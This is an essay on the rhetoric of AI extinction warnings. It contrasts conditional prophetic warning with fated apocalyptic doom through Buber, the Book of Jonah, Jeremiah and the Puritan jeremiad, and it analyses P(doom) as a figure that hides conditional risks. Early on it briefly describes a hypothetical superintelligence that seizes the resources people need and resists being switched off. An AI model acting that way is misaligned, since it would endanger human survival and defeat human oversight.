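# Conditional Warning and Fated Doom in AI Extinction Rhetoric

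## What prophecy, apocalypse and AI extinction warning mean

A prediction of disaster can present the disaster as something its hearers can prevent or as inevitable. Suppose one speaker tells a town below a cracked dam, "Mend the dam or you will drown", and another says, "You will drown, whatever you do." Both foresee the same flood, and they may be equally frightened and equally sure about the crack, but they disagree about whether anything the townspeople do will make a difference. Townspeople who believe the first speaker have a reason to fetch tools, while those who believe the second have a reason to pray or say their goodbyes, but none to repair the dam.

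The call to mend the dam is a conditional warning, which announces a disaster that will come only if the hearers do not change what they are doing. Speakers often leave the "if" unspoken, as Jonah does in the Bible when he tells the people of Nineveh flatly that their city will fall. The other speaker announces fated doom, a disaster certain to come whatever anyone does. Townspeople who cannot stop a flood might still move uphill. In human extinction, the subject of the gravest warnings about artificial intelligence, people would have nowhere to move, so it matters a great deal whether the speaker thinks they can still prevent it.

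Commentators often call AI extinction warnings "prophetic" or "apocalyptic", and sometimes mean little more than "far-sighted" or "overwrought". Scholars of religion use both words more precisely.

### The terms

In everyday English a prophecy is a prediction, but for the prophets of the Hebrew Bible, among them Amos, Isaiah and Jeremiah, prediction was part of a larger task. They spoke in God's name to a particular people at a particular moment, often about injustice or misplaced confidence, and told them where their conduct was leading. Speech in the prophetic mode warns a community of coming disaster while leaving it room to change course. The American jeremiad, a public lament over a nation's broken promise, descends from this tradition.

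"Apocalypse" comes from the Greek word for an unveiling. As a genre, an apocalypse is a text in which a seer learns hidden things, typically from an angel, and often learns the course of history up to its end. The main biblical examples are the later chapters of Daniel and the Book of Revelation. In popular usage, the word now refers to the catastrophe rather than the unveiling, and any large enough disaster counts. An AI warning may be apocalyptic in this loose sense simply because it concerns the end of humanity, without describing a fixed course of events. A speaker in the apocalyptic mode, however, presents history as moving toward an end that people can prepare for or endure but cannot alter.

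An AI extinction warning is a public statement that AI will or may cause the death of every human. Most such warnings concern superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans at nearly every mental task. The usual argument is that developers have no reliable way to give such a system the goals they intend. A system with other goals might take over resources that people need to survive, and people might be unable to switch it off because it could out-plan them.

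Speakers often express the danger as a number, P(doom), which is their estimated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The notation comes from probability theory, but the quantity is informal. Some speakers count only extinction, others include a permanent loss of human control, and many give no date. P(doom) is a person's degree of belief, not a measured frequency like an insurer's figure for house fires.

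### Buber's prophet and apocalyptic writer

The contrast between the two modes owes much to the Jewish philosopher Martin Buber (1878–1965). His best-known book is *I and Thou* (1923). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Martin Buber* explains that the book describes two ways of relating to whatever one meets. One can reduce it to an "it" or encounter it as a "Thou", a partner in dialogue. Buber read the Bible in the same way, as a conversation between God and human beings who are free to answer as they choose.

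Buber (1957), in *Prophecy, Apocalyptic, and the Historical Hour*, first published in 1954, distinguishes the prophet, who addresses people who can still choose and whose choice helps to decide what happens, from the apocalyptic writer, who describes a future already settled. The essay rests on Buber's belief that human beings have the power of "actually choosing between the ways", a phrase Millen (1984) quotes in *Martin Buber as Interpreter of the Bible*. Millen finds the same thought in Buber's earlier book on Moses, where the true prophet foretells no unchangeable future and instead "announces a present that requires human choice and decision".

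Jeremiah was Buber's purest example of a prophet. He stood at the gate of the Jerusalem temple and attacked the belief that God would never let his own house and city fall. *The Faith of the Bible*, Friedman's chapter on Buber's biblical writings, compares him with Deutero-Isaiah, the name scholars give to the author of the later part of Isaiah. Deutero-Isaiah spoke to a people in adversity who had come to see God as a punisher, and he opposed that belief as firmly as Jeremiah had opposed complacency. For Buber, then, a prophet answers the situation in front of him and need not be gloomy.

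Buber's *Paths in Utopia*, a book about socialism, distinguishes two forms of eschatology, the doctrine of last things. In the prophetic form, every person addressed has some power, "in a degree not to be determined beforehand", to help prepare the world's redemption through decisions and deeds. In the apocalyptic form, the whole process, down to its hour, is "fixed from everlasting", and people are only its tools. They may learn the course of events and be given a part in it, but they cannot change it.

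Buber claimed only that a prophet's hearers have some influence over the outcome, not that they control it or that anyone can say in advance how much influence they have. A speaker who thinks the chance of escape is slim can therefore still speak in the prophetic mode. People also act in the apocalyptic scheme, but as tools. They may fight the last battle or carry out the revolution, but they have no say in how it ends.

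Buber was writing about redemption, which a warning of extinction does not promise, so his definition needs some adapting before it fits a warning about AI. His test of whether the people addressed have a share in determining the outcome still applies.

### What Buber used the contrast for

Buber had political reasons for preferring the prophet. Mendes-Flohr (2008), in *The Kingdom of God*, traces them to the Bavarian revolution of 1918–19. In February 1919 Buber went to Munich to meet the revolution's leader, Kurt Eisner, and his comrades. The day after an assassin killed Eisner, Buber wrote to a friend that among the revolutionaries he had sometimes felt like Cassandra, the Trojan seer whose true warnings nobody believed. Some ten weeks later counter-revolutionary troops beat his closest friend, Gustav Landauer, to death. Buber came to regard the wish to redeem the world in a single stroke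 as noble and disastrous. He wanted slow work inside history, in every ordinary sphere of life, which the 1954 essay calls "prophetic politics" and contrasts with "apocalyptic politics". The apocalyptic politicians he had known were impatient rather than resigned.

In *Paths in Utopia*, Buber applied the contrast between prophecy and apocalypse to socialism. Marx and Engels had divided socialists into the scientific and the utopian. At first they used "utopian" for Saint-Simon, Fourier and Owen, who had designed better societies before industry had developed enough, in Marx's view, to show where history was going. Later they used it for anyone who rejected their account of economic development. Buber answered that Marxism has a utopia too, but places it after the revolution, when the state is supposed to wither away. He argued that Marxism had inherited the apocalyptic form of eschatology,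 with a necessary course of history in place of God's decree and the working class as its instrument. He thought some of the so-called utopians had inherited the prophetic form, because they appealed to justice and human will.

Wycoff (2021), in *Between Prophecy and Apocalypse*, points out that Buber kept Engels's division but reversed the verdict. Utopian communities often fail, but in Buber's view less catastrophically than revolutions. He put his hope in the kibbutzim, the cooperative settlements of Jewish Palestine, and called the two poles of socialism "Moscow" and "Jerusalem".

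The socialist case matters for AI because it is secular. If a law of economic history can take the place of the divine decree in Daniel, so can a supposed law of technological progress. A secular speaker is speaking in Buber's apocalyptic mode when they say that competition between companies and states will produce superintelligence, that superintelligence will end humanity, and that no decision can alter either step.

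### Where the contrast blurs

The prophet and the apocalyptic writer are ideal types, simplified models that each isolate one feature so that a reader can look for it. Actual texts seldom keep to one model, since a prophet can pass a sentence that sounds final and an apocalypse can urge people to change. In Amos 5, the prophet declares that Israel has fallen and will not rise again, but two verses later God tells Israel to seek him and live. In Jeremiah 7, the prophet promises the people that they may stay in their land if they amend their ways, and a few lines later God forbids him even to pray for them. Revelation is introduced as showing what must soon take place, yet in its second chapter Christ tells the church at Ephesus to repent and threatens to remove its lampstand if it does not.

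Buber granted that Marxism, one of his own examples, contains a prophetic element, but he thought the apocalyptic element had overpowered it. According to Fischoff's 1958 introduction to Buber's book, the sociologist Henrik Infield, who studied cooperative settlements firsthand, went further and rejected the either/or altogether. Infield held that scientific socialism has both utopian and apocalyptic traits, and that utopian socialism has, at least in part, the traits of scientific socialism.

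Buber traced the prophetic form to Israel and the apocalyptic to ancient Persia, which makes the form he distrusted look foreign to Judaism. Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, resisted this separation of the apocalyptic from Judaism. As Mendes-Flohr reports, Scholem held that the vision of a redeemer who breaks the hold of history lies too deep in the human psyche to be dislodged, and he faulted Buber for playing down messianism in Hasidism, the Jewish pietist movement. If Scholem is right, the apocalyptic mode is a constant temptation for prophetic traditions rather than a separate tradition.

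Wycoff instead criticises the prophetic side. Buber treated socialist cooperatives as groundwork for the redemption of the world, which Wycoff reads as a teleological view of history, one in which events move towards a goal. Wycoff finds this view more troubling because Buber joined it to a nationalist idea of Jewish identity. The criticism matters for the contrast between prophecy and apocalypse because someone who lets people choose how to reach an outcome, but is sure they will reach it, also treats the future as partly fixed. Buber's own prophetic socialism may therefore leave the future less open than his definition of prophecy requires.

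Inconsistent vocabulary adds to the trouble. Samuel Hayim Brody, who edited and introduced *Schriften zum Messianismus* (2015), the critical edition of Buber's writings on messianism, notes that Buber used "messianism" in many senses, some of them contradictory, and that later scholars have conflated "messianic", "eschatological" and "apocalyptic". Millen complains that Buber's account of prophecy is metaphorical and unsystematic, and that his prophet seems to receive a sense of God's presence and a direction but hardly any definite content. This is a real gap, because people weighing a warning need to know what the disaster is, what would cause it and what would prevent it. Jeremiah's speech at the temple gate is more specific than Buber's theory, since he demanded honest dealing between neighbours and an end to the oppression of foreigners, orphans and widows.

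The contrast is still useful despite these objections, but it works much better on particular statements than on whole books, movements or people. An author can announce fated doom on one page and call for a treaty on the next, and a reader who has already labelled the author "apocalyptic" will miss the proposal.

Buber had been classified this way himself. At a meeting of religious socialists in Heppenheim in 1928, he said that it was no use to call "utopian" what nobody had yet tested. The chairman classed him as a utopian socialist and left it at that. Buber called this "annihilation by labels". Critics can use "apocalyptic" the same way in arguments about AI, as a substitute for a reply. The label describes what a speaker thinks people can do about a disaster, and the speaker may be right, as a doctor sometimes is when telling a patient that nothing will cure a disease.

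### Four claims that sound alike

Much of the confusion over AI warnings comes from the word "will". A person who says "AI will kill us all" may be making any of four claims, which differ in what people could still do if the claim were true.

| Claim | What the speaker believes | What people can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very likely | Extinction has a high probability, say 90% | Perhaps a great deal; the number alone does not tell |
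| Causally determined | Past events and the laws of nature fix the outcome | Their actions may be among the causes |
| Inevitable whatever we do | Extinction follows on every course open to us | Nothing that prevents it |
| Certain if a condition holds | Extinction follows if, for example, someone builds superintelligence with present methods | Keep the condition from coming about |

A high probability is compatible with a great deal of room for action, as a little arithmetic shows. Suppose a speaker thinks that AI will cause extinction with probability 0.9 if companies race ahead and 0.05 if they stop, and expects them to race with probability 0.8. The speaker's P(doom) is then

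0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73.

Someone else might put the risk at 73% whether companies race or stop. Both speakers would give the same answer in a survey. The first speaker's warning is a reason to stop, because they think stopping would cut the danger from 90% to 5%, while the second thinks stopping would leave the chance of survival at 27%. They disagree about the gap between two conditional probabilities, the risk if companies race and the risk if they stop, and a single P(doom) doesn't show that gap.

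Determinism is the view that earlier states of the world, together with the laws of nature, fix everything that happens later. Fatalism is the belief that an outcome will happen whatever we do. Determinism does not imply fatalism, though people easily confuse the two. Greek philosophers discussed this mistake as the Lazy Argument: if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, so calling one is pointless. The Stoics, who believed in fate, replied that the doctor's visit may be fated too, and that you would not recover without it. Likewise, in a deterministic world, the dam may hold because the townspeople mended it, and they may have mended it because somebody warned them, so determinism is not a reason to stop giving warnings.

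Fatalism also differs from believing that extinction is highly probable. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 99% may still think the remaining 1% depends on what people do, and may work to prevent extinction. A strict fatalist denies that the outcome depends on what people do. Buber's apocalyptic writer does not have to go that far, because people who serve as tools of history contribute to the result even though they cannot change it.

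Conditional certainty is the claim that hearers most often mistake for fatalism, because the speaker sounds so sure. "If any laboratory builds superintelligence with present methods, everyone will die" expresses complete confidence about what would follow from building it, but leaves open whether any laboratory will. A speaker who accepts this claim and thinks there is a 30% chance that somebody builds such a system is committed to a P(doom) of at least 30%. The warning is still conditional, and an effective ban would prevent the deaths it describes. It becomes fated doom when the speaker adds that somebody is bound to build the system whatever governments, companies and the public decide. That added claim is about politics and human behaviour, so it needs its own evidence, however strong the technical case for the danger.

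## How Jonah's flat announcement of doom carried a condition

In the Book of Jonah, a prophet announces a disaster without an "if" and is furious when it does not come. A prophet of that name appears in 2 Kings, in the reign of Jeroboam II of Israel in the eighth century BCE, but most scholars think the book was written much later. According to *Who knows?* (Cook, 2019), most commentaries now regard it almost entirely as fiction. The book therefore shows how an ancient author, writing for readers who knew the prophets well, thought a city might respond to an unqualified threat, but it is not evidence that Assyrians ever listened to a Hebrew prophet.

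### Five words in Nineveh

God orders Jonah to go to the Assyrian city of Nineveh because of its wickedness, but Jonah boards a ship going the other way. He goes to Nineveh after a storm, three days inside a fish and a second order. The city is three days' walk across. Jonah walks for one day and calls out five Hebrew words, *od arba'im yom ve-Nineveh nehpakhet* ("Forty days more, and Nineveh shall be overthrown!").

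The narrator records nothing else of the sermon. Jonah does not name the god who sent him, accuse the city of anything, ask anyone to repent or mention mercy. Yates (2016), in *The “Weeping Prophet” and “Pouting Prophet” in Dialogue*, cites commentators who think he left these things out because he hoped the Ninevites would ignore him. Cook also finds the sermon half-hearted, and notes that the narrator never says whether these are the words, or all the words, that God gave Jonah. The king of Nineveh later seems to know that the city's violence is the problem, so perhaps Jonah said more. In that case the narrator chose to leave out the parts that would have told the Ninevites what to do.

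The Ninevites work out the condition anyway. They believe God, proclaim a fast and put on sackcloth. When the news reaches the king, he sits in ashes and orders a fast that his subjects have already begun, extending it to the cattle and sheep. Cook takes this as a joke at the king's expense. The king also tells everyone to give up their evil ways, and explains why: "Who knows? God may turn and relent". SIL, an organisation that helps Bible translators, explains "who knows?" as an idiom meaning that nobody knows whether a thing will happen, and suggests "perhaps" as a translation. The captain of Jonah's ship reasoned the same way during the storm, when he woke Jonah and told him to pray because perhaps his god would save them. Both men act because they might be spared, though neither has been promised it.

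God sees what the Ninevites do and relents, and the forty days pass without Nineveh's overthrow. The rabbis of the Talmud noticed that the verse mentions the Ninevites' deeds but not their sackcloth and fasting. In Sefaria's *Yonah # 4*, a speaker reminds his own fasting congregation of this so that they will not mistake the ritual for a change in conduct.

Jonah is so angry that he asks to die. He tells God that he ran away because he knew that God was merciful and would relent. Scholars disagree about why God's mercy upset him. *Why Does God Really Spare Nineveh?*, an essay on the website TheTorah.com, emphasises his public humiliation, because under Deuteronomy 18 a failed prediction shows that God did not send the prophet, though Maimonides later exempted threats from this test. Walton (1992), in *The Object Lesson of Jonah 4:5-7*, thinks Jonah found the city's repentance too shallow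 to deserve a reprieve. Jonah's complaint shows that he never thought the sentence was final. He flatly announced the end of Nineveh while fearing that it would not happen. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy has used this predicament in his theory of catastrophe.

### The rule at the potter's house

Jonah attributes Nineveh's escape to God's character. In Jeremiah 18, God states the same idea as a rule. He sends Jeremiah to watch a potter rework a spoiled pot into a different one, then explains that if he declares he will uproot and destroy a nation, and it turns from its evil, he will relent. Likewise, if he promises to build up a nation and it does evil, he will take back the good he intended. Anyone who accepts this rule will understand every such announcement as conditional, even when the prophet states no condition.

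Yates reads the third chapter of Jonah as an application of Jeremiah's rule because the two passages share their key words. In both, people turn (*shuv*) from their evil (*ra'ah*) and God relents (*naham*) from the disaster (also *ra'ah*). He adds that only these two passages extend the idea to nations other than Israel and Judah. Cook reports that the biblical scholar James Nogalski suggested the whole book of Jonah is a midrash, an interpretive retelling, of Jeremiah's rule.

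The rule accounts well for what the book's first readers would have understood, but it does not explain how the Ninevites knew what to do, since nobody in the story tells them about it. Cook notes that Jeremiah's audience was Judah, even though the rule's wording covers any nation. When Jeremiah urges the people of Judah to change, they answer that it is no use and that they will go on following their own plans.

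The rule also makes forgiveness sound more automatic than the story does. The king would not need to say "who knows?" if he could count on the rule, and the Israelite prophet Joel asks the same question in the same words. Niditch (2024), in *The Book of Jonah*, cites several scholars who think the book is about God's freedom to destroy or spare as he likes. *Why Does God Really Spare Nineveh?* describes the biblical scholar Michael Fishbane's view that repentance makes forgiveness possible but does not oblige God to grant it.

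On that view the warning is still conditional, but the condition is weaker. The Ninevites will die unless they change, though changing might not save them. Many ordinary warnings have this form. A doctor who warns a patient that smoking will kill him is not promising that he will live if he stops.

### A messenger and forty days' notice

Another account is that sending Jonah at all implied the condition. A god who only wanted to destroy Nineveh would not have needed to send a prophet or give forty days' notice. *The Book of Jonah* (2022), a different essay from Niditch's, says God wants to warn the Ninevites that he will destroy them unless they change. In Genesis 19, by contrast, the angels who come to destroy Sodom tell Lot to get his family out but do not warn the rest of the city.

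A story in 2 Kings 20 supports this account. The prophet Isaiah tells King Hezekiah, who is ill, to put his house in order because he will die. Hezekiah prays, and before Isaiah has left the palace grounds, God sends him back to promise the king fifteen more years. Isaiah's first message was as unqualified as Jonah's. He gave no deadline and told the king only to prepare for his death. Hezekiah still had time to respond because the warning came before the death it predicted.

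The figure of forty days is uncertain. The Septuagint, the ancient Greek translation, has three days, and Cook prefers that number, mainly because "three days" recurs in the story. A medieval commentator in Sefaria's *Jonah* remarked that God's first order to Jonah mentions the city's evil but not the forty days. Three days would still be notice, but short notice, since the city takes three days to cross.

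A more serious difficulty is that a messenger can also deliver a verdict, as a judge does when reading out a sentence the prisoner is not invited to change. Walton sees only a pronouncement of judgment in Jonah's words. *Why Does God Really Spare Nineveh?* adds to the difficulty by arguing that the original tale had no repentance. In this reconstruction, God sends Jonah to a city of fools, people and livestock bellow together in sackcloth, and God spares them all out of pity. An editor later inserted the lines about turning from evil. One piece of evidence is that the king's decree covers people and animals until it suddenly refers to the violence in their hands, which can only describe people. Another is that God never mentions repentance when he explains himself to Jonah at the end, an omission that Isaac Abravanel, a commentator born in 1437, had already found strange.

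The reconstruction is plausible, but it concerns an earlier version that nobody has now. In the book we have, Jonah's complaint is the best support for the messenger account. He refused to go because he suspected that God was sending him to save the city.

### A verb with two meanings

The last of Jonah's five words, *nehpakhet*, comes from a verb meaning to turn over. Genesis uses the same verb for the destruction of Sodom and Gomorrah. In the form Jonah uses, it can also mean to change, as when Samuel tells Saul that he will turn into another man. Jonah's sentence could therefore mean that in forty days Nineveh will be a ruin, or that it will be a different place. Cook thinks the ambiguity may be deliberate. Sasson's translation of the verse in *Jonah Struggles with God's Compassion* (2023) leaves the word in Hebrew. My Jewish Learning's *Yevamot 98* describes a Talmudic discussion that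 may echo the second meaning, in which Rabbi Nahman bar Yitzhak speaks of Nineveh's fortune turning from bad to good.

If both meanings are present, the sentence amounts to "Nineveh will be either destroyed or transformed", which is logically equivalent to "if Nineveh is not transformed, it will be destroyed", so the pun supplies the missing condition. If the verb means only "transformed", Jonah made an accurate prediction but gave no warning.

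Not everyone accepts the double meaning. The translators' note in Logos Bible Software's *Jonah 3:4* explains the verb as meaning only imminent destruction and compares it with the fate of Sodom. Ben Zvi, in *Jonah 4:11 and the Metaprophetic Character of the Book of Jonah*, accepts the pun but thinks that only readers who know how the story continues can notice it. Jonah and the Ninevites both understand the message as an announcement of destruction, and the king hopes "that we may not perish".

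Ben Zvi's position fits the story best. The pun shows in hindsight that Jonah spoke more truly than he knew, but it cannot explain why the Ninevites put on sackcloth. The account based on the pun is also the least useful of the three for reading other warnings, since few warnings depend on a word that means both ruin and reform.

### Micah's threat and Ezekiel's watchman

People argue over this question in Jeremiah 26. Jeremiah has told the crowd at the Jerusalem temple that God will destroy the building if they do not listen, and priests and prophets demand his death. Some of the elders then recall Micah, who about a century earlier had announced that Jerusalem would become a heap of rubble. Like Jonah's, Micah's announcement, preserved in Micah 3, states no condition. The elders point out that King Hezekiah did not kill Micah. Hezekiah feared God and pleaded with him, and God relented.

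The elders took Jerusalem's survival as the result of Micah's warning, not as proof that he had been wrong. They also saw it as a reason to spare the next prophet who gave such a warning. This is good evidence that at least some people in Judah, or the author who wrote their speech, heard a condition in a flat announcement without being told of one. Others were unwilling to hear it. Yates points out that the same chapter tells how King Jehoiakim killed the prophet Uriah for preaching the same message as Jeremiah. Jehoiakim later cut up a scroll of Jeremiah's prophecies and burned it piece by piece.

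This chapter also has a "perhaps", spoken by God, who sends Jeremiah to the temple because perhaps the people will listen and turn. The king of Nineveh was unsure how God would respond to people who changed, but here the uncertainty is about whether the people will change at all.

In Ezekiel 33, a watchman who sees an army coming must blow a trumpet. Anyone who hears it and takes no notice is responsible for their own death, but if the watchman keeps quiet, God holds him responsible. God then appoints Ezekiel as Israel's watchman. The image fits a conditional warning because a trumpet is only worth blowing if people can still get behind the walls. But the watchman's duty is only to make sure people hear the warning, whether or not they act on it.

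Later in the chapter God states the condition that Jonah left unsaid. Even after he has told a wicked man "You shall surely die", which sounds final, the man will live if he gives up his sin, returns what he has stolen and does what is right. God is answering people in despair, who say they are rotting away because of their sins and ask how they can live. He replies that he takes no pleasure in anyone's death, and tells them to turn back.

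### Sentences past recall

Some other prophetic threats seem to lack the condition that Jonah's carried. Cook quotes the scholar Thomas Overholt's claim that "the prophetic threat is never unconditional", but several passages count against it. God tells Jeremiah three times to stop praying for Judah. Jeremiah prays anyway, and God answers that he would not relent even if Moses and Samuel were pleading for them. In Ezekiel 24, God says that he will not hold back, spare or relent. Amos pleads for Israel after each of two visions of disaster, and God relents each time. In the next vision, God says that he will not pass over Israel's offences again, and Amos does not plead.

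Most of these refusals came after earlier warnings. Yates explains God's ban on Jeremiah's prayers as a response to the people's refusal to turn back after repeated calls. On this explanation, the prophets' warnings were conditional at first, but the time to meet the condition ran out. Similarly, telling the townspeople below the cracked dam to mend it is good advice until the wall gives way, after which the most honest thing anyone can tell them is that the water is coming.

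King Josiah is a harder case, because he did change. According to 2 Kings, he destroyed the shrines of other gods, restored the Passover and turned to God more completely than any king before him. God still held to his decision to reject Jerusalem, because of what Josiah's grandfather Manasseh had done. Josiah gained only a delay. The prophetess Huldah told him that he would die before the disaster, and Jerusalem fell to the Babylonians about two decades after his death. By Jeremiah's rule, a reform on that scale should have been enough to save the city. The biblical writers evidently disagreed on whether repentance always works, and no reading of Jonah can settle the question for the rest of the Bible.

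### Guillaume's Nineveh

There is even some doubt about whether God spares Nineveh in the Book of Jonah. While Jonah waits outside the city to see what happens, God grows a plant to shade him and then sends a worm to kill it. Jonah is angry again. The book ends with God's reply, which most translations make a question. Jonah cared about a plant that came up in a night, so should God not care about Nineveh, with its more than 120,000 people who cannot tell their right hand from their left, and all its animals?

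Translators added the question mark. Biblical Hebrew had none, and this verse lacks the particle that usually introduces a question. Guillaume (2006), in *The End of Jonah is the Beginning of Wisdom*, therefore reads it as a statement: "as for me, I will not grieve over Nineveh". Alan Cooper had proposed the same reading in 1993, and by Guillaume's account nobody else had accepted it.

Guillaume gives several arguments for this reading. Hebrew writers do sometimes leave a question unmarked, but most such verses make sense only as questions, whereas this one also makes sense as a statement. In the prophets, the verb for "grieve" or "pity" almost always appears with a "not", many times in Ezekiel, and nobody reads those refusals as questions. The plant also dies, and Guillaume remarks in *Rhetorical Reading Redundant* (2009) that God could have brought it back to life if he had wanted it to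 stand for a rescued city.

In the later article, a reply to Ben Zvi, Guillaume goes further and argues that God in this book "dons the robes of fate", settling in advance when each city will fall. On this reading, the Ninevites' repentance wins them a reprieve, but whether they sin or repent makes little difference to the city's end. If Guillaume is right, the Bible's best-known story of a conditional warning is closer to a story of fated doom.

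Ben Zvi agrees that the Hebrew can be read as a statement but argues that it can equally be read as a question. In Genesis 27, Isaac asks "Are you really my son Esau?" without a question particle. The contrast between the plant and the city also suggests a question, because God seems to be reasoning from the smaller case to the larger. If Jonah can pity a plant he did nothing to grow, God can surely pity a city full of people. Most scholars read the verse as a question, but Ben Zvi thinks the author wanted readers to keep both possibilities in mind, since they knew that Nineveh had eventually been destroyed.

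The Babylonian king Nabopolassar destroyed Nineveh in 612 BCE, well over a century after the reign of Jeroboam II. *Eternal Delight and Deliciousness*, an article in the same exchange, argues that the book's picture of the city draws on traditions about a magnificent place that had long since disappeared. Readers who knew this history could believe that Nineveh survived the forty days but was still destroyed in the end. Walton, who reads the last verse as expressing compassion, says that God postponed the punishment without forgiving the sin. Jeremiah's rule supports a similar conclusion, since a nation that goes back to doing evil can lose whatever good God has promised it.

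Guillaume's translation is possible, but the story doesn't support his determinism. God sees what the Ninevites do, and he relents. Even if he refuses at the end to spare the city for good, their actions got it past the deadline, and given when the book is set, several generations lived and died there before the Babylonians came. A temporary reprieve can still be worth having, though it may take continual effort to maintain. A ban on building superintelligence, for example, would protect people only as long as governments and companies kept to it.

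### Reading a warning that has no "if"

People often leave the "if" out of warnings. A parent who shouts "You're going to fall!" at a child on a high wall wants the child to climb down. Adding "unless you climb down" would take longer and frighten the child less. A missing "if" is therefore poor evidence of fatalism, though as Ezekiel 24 shows, it is no evidence of a hidden condition either. A reader has to look at the circumstances of the warning.

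The audience is often the best clue to whether an announcement of doom carries a condition. Jonah speaks in Nineveh, to the only people who can change how the city behaves. The prophet Nahum also announces the city's destruction, but he tells Judah to celebrate its festivals because the oppressor is finished. His message comforts Nineveh's victims and does not depend on the Ninevites repenting. Like Jonah, a scientist who tells legislators that AI will kill everyone is talking to people who could pass a law against building it. The same sentence in a farewell letter to a friend would be harder to take as a call to action.

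Jonah did not tell the Ninevites what to change, and his warning worked only because they already knew what was wrong with their city. People who hear that a new technology will kill them may not know what needs to change. If the speaker never mentions a law, a treaty or a decision that would make a difference, the warning may be useless to everyone else, even if the speaker means it conditionally.

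Forty days also gave the Ninevites enough time to hear Jonah, tell the king and mend their ways. A warning with no stated deadline can leave time to act too, as Isaiah's did for Hezekiah. In either case, the hearers must be able to act in time to prevent the disaster. A speaker who says the deadline has already passed is no longer giving a conditional warning, even if they used the same words to give one last year.

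## The American jeremiad and AI writing that resembles it

The Puritan ministers of seventeenth-century New England warned their own people by reminding them why God had brought the first settlers to America, listing the ways later generations had failed him, and calling on them to take up the original purpose again. Jonah, a foreigner in Nineveh, told the city nothing about its past and offered it no future beyond the fortieth day. Scholars call the Puritan kind of sermon a jeremiad, after the prophet Jeremiah, and have traced the form through American politics to the present. Some AI warnings follow a similar pattern.

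### Torrey's election sermon

Puritan ministers preached jeremiads mostly on special days appointed by the government, according to 9Marks' article *The American Jeremiad*, reposted by The Aquila Report. These included election days and militia reviews, but the form best suited days when the whole colony fasted because of a crisis. The article takes its outline of the sermons from Andrew Murphy's book *Prodigal Nation*. The minister laments the present, contrasts it with the purity of the founding generation, and calls for repentance, promising that God will not forsake people who return to him. Chronologically, the three parts are promise, decline and renewal.

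Samuel Torrey, the pastor of Weymouth, delivered *A plea for the life of dying religion* to the General Assembly of Massachusetts in Boston on 16 May 1683, the colony's election day. He argued that religion was New England's life, that it was dying, and that the colony's political life would die with it.

Torrey traces the promise to the colony's origins. He tells the assembly that God brought their fathers over "with a gracious design to give Religion a being" in a land of darkness. He says they were a people set apart for that purpose and had prospered as long as they listened to God's word. The quotation is from the text put online by Linguistic DNA, a research project on early modern English.

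Since then their worship had become formal and hypocritical. Torrey complained that they had announced reforms before without meaning them. Increase Mather wrote in his preface to the printed sermon that "N-England is not to be found in N-England". He said that sins that were rare thirty years earlier had become common, and that a meeting of the churches to find out why God was displeased had achieved very little. People may not have really behaved better thirty years earlier. The Christian Century quotes Murphy's view that jeremiads "tell us far more about the present situation" than about the past they describe.

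To bring about the renewal, Torrey told his hearers to act quickly, pray for God's spirit, revive religion in their own lives, and suppress the general sins of the time. He also stated the condition that Jonah left out. "If you do thus chuse Life, all will be well with New-England", he said, but if they refused they would probably destroy themselves and "all posterity".

Torrey quoted Ezekiel's watchman to show that New England's ministers had warned people for years, so anyone who perished now would have only themselves to blame. To hurry those who still had time, he also quoted God's refusal to relent in Ezekiel 24, though he added that it would be a great mercy if it were not already too late.

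Yet the sermon ends in something close to celebration. Torrey says that God may punish New England, but will do so as a refiner purifies metal, and will not break his covenant. Torrey looks forward to the rejoicing "when God thus saves New-England", which assumes that God will. This turn was less abrupt to a Puritan than it seems now. According to The Nation's *How Should We Remember the Puritans?*, Puritan preachers taught that the more unworthy people felt before God, the more reason they had to hope. A minister could therefore encourage his congregation by telling them how bad they were.

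### Bercovitch on threat and progress

The literary scholar Sacvan Bercovitch studied this mixture of threat and hope in *The American Jeremiad* (1978). According to Wood's summary of the book in *Notes on The American Jeremiad*, the European jeremiad described a static society, forever falling away from its mythic roots, and left its audience with their guilt. American preachers added the idea of progress. They set out a standard, showed how the people had fallen from it, and described the ideal society that would follow when the people returned to it. Bercovitch wrote that the form moves forward "with prophetic assurance" to a resolution that includes both the promise and the condemnation.

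On Bercovitch's account, a disaster no longer counts against the promise. If God is refining New England, then a war or a bad harvest shows that he still has plans for it. The closing pages of Torrey's sermon fit this very well, but other parts fit less well. He warns that a people who destroy their religion "perish inevitably", and that it is hard to find any such people who recovered. He also says that religion itself can never die, though one people or another may lose it, so God could keep his promises to the world without preserving New England. Bercovitch's account matches Torrey's conclusion but overstates his confidence in it.

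Bercovitch was more interested in what the form did to Americans who criticised their country. Nori's *Introduction* (2008) opens a forum on Bercovitch's work in which Werner Sollors quotes the central claim that exposing social flaws in the United States had become "part of a ritual of socialization" that in effect strengthens the mainstream culture. A critic who accuses America of betraying its ideals has to appeal to those ideals, and the audience comes away more attached to them. Bercovitch called this "the Americanization of dissent". In Commonplace's *On The American Jeremiad*, the English professor Gerald Graff compares it to no-fault insurance, because America proves its goodness when it does right and proves itself even better when it condemns its own crimes.

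John M. Murphy, whom Wood also quotes, argued in a study of Robert Kennedy's rhetoric that the jeremiad turns attention to the sins of individuals and away from faults in institutions, so that the people must improve while the system stays as it is. He called it "a rhetoric of social control".

Graff at first resisted Bercovitch's argument, asking what was so bad about measuring the country against an ideal if doing so sometimes led it to correct an evil. Bercovitch's example was a protester from Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 movement against economic inequality, who said that the richest one per cent had stolen the American Dream. Graff thought that appeals of this kind had helped to decide the 2012 elections. He changed his mind because he decided that if the one per cent had swindled everyone else, the swindle was wrong whether or not it was un-American, and that talking as if America had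 invented fairness only confuses people. That is a good reason to prefer a plainer argument, but it doesn't answer his first question, because by his own account the jeremiad had worked.

Other scholars have objected to the scope of Bercovitch's theory. Christopher Looby, introducing a 2013 Commonplace discussion in *The American Jeremiad at 35*, reports that critics fault Bercovitch for relying on a narrow set of famous books, for treating the United States in isolation, and for seeming to embrace the idea of American uniqueness that he set out to analyse. A contributor to the same discussion, in *The Future in/the Future of Bercovitch's Jeremiad*, was reluctant to agree that things happened in Puritan America "as nowhere else". Keller (2020), in *Ambiguities of Prophecy*, argues that scholars have wrongly treated all the prophetic rhetoric of the American founding era as jeremiad. He finds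 three types, only one of which is the jeremiad, a call to political action.

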